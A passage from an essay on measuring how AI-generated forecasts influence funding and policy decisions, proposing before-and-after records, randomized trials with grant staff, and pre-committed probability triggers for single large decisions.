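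Vivalt suggests that AI systems might use forecasts in their own work even if people don't, for instance when an AI agent drafts a budget and checks how likely each project is to finish on time. Abramovitch, replying to a similar argument, said that AI systems able to use forecasts could also make them, so donors needn't pay for forecasts now. His point is reasonable for general forecasting tools but weaker for accuracy tests, because a company selling an AI agent has less reason to pay for a test that might embarrass it.

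### How to measure influence

An organisation could start by recording its intended choice, its reasons and how likely the important outcomes seem, both before and after seeing a forecast, as suggested earlier for British departments. These records would give the Forecasting Research Institute a better measure than citations, and it could publish totals without revealing any client's secrets. But people also change their minds for other reasons, so a simple before-and-after comparison would give the forecast too much credit.

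Randomizing access to forecasts solves that problem. A funder could have its staff record a provisional decision on every proposal, then show them an AI forecast of the project's prospects for a randomly chosen half of the proposals. Coefficient Giving would be a good place to try this, because its staff already forecast the results of their grants and it made more than 200 technical AI safety grants in 2025. If staff would change 5% of their decisions without a forecast, a trial with 100 proposals in each group could reliably detect a rise to about 17%. Detecting a smaller effect would require more proposals.

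The funder would then have to find out whether the changed decisions were better. Reviewers could grade the projects two years later without knowing which ones had forecasts. Rejected proposals would have no results to grade unless the funder also funded a few borderline ones at random. Top leaders make too few decisions for this kind of trial, but the officials who prepare their options make more.

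For a single large decision, the best substitute is to agree in advance which forecast would trigger which action. Suppose a funder doubts that it needs a new AI benchmark. Before commissioning a forecast, it commits in writing to spend $5 million on a new benchmark if the forecast puts the chance of the existing one becoming useless within two years at 60% or more, and nothing otherwise. If the forecast is 75% and the funder pays, the record is good evidence that the forecast changed the decision. If the funder doesn't pay, it has to explain why. If nobody can name a probability that would change the decision, the funder doesn't need to buy the forecast.

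Siegel wants more research on commitments like this. A leader could cheat by setting a trigger that the forecast is unlikely to reach, so someone outside the leader's office should approve the trigger before anyone makes the forecast. The leaders who ignored Siegel's forecasts to protect their control would probably refuse these terms. Leaders who volunteer for a trial will tend to be the most willing to change their minds, so success with them wouldn't show that the tools work on the others.
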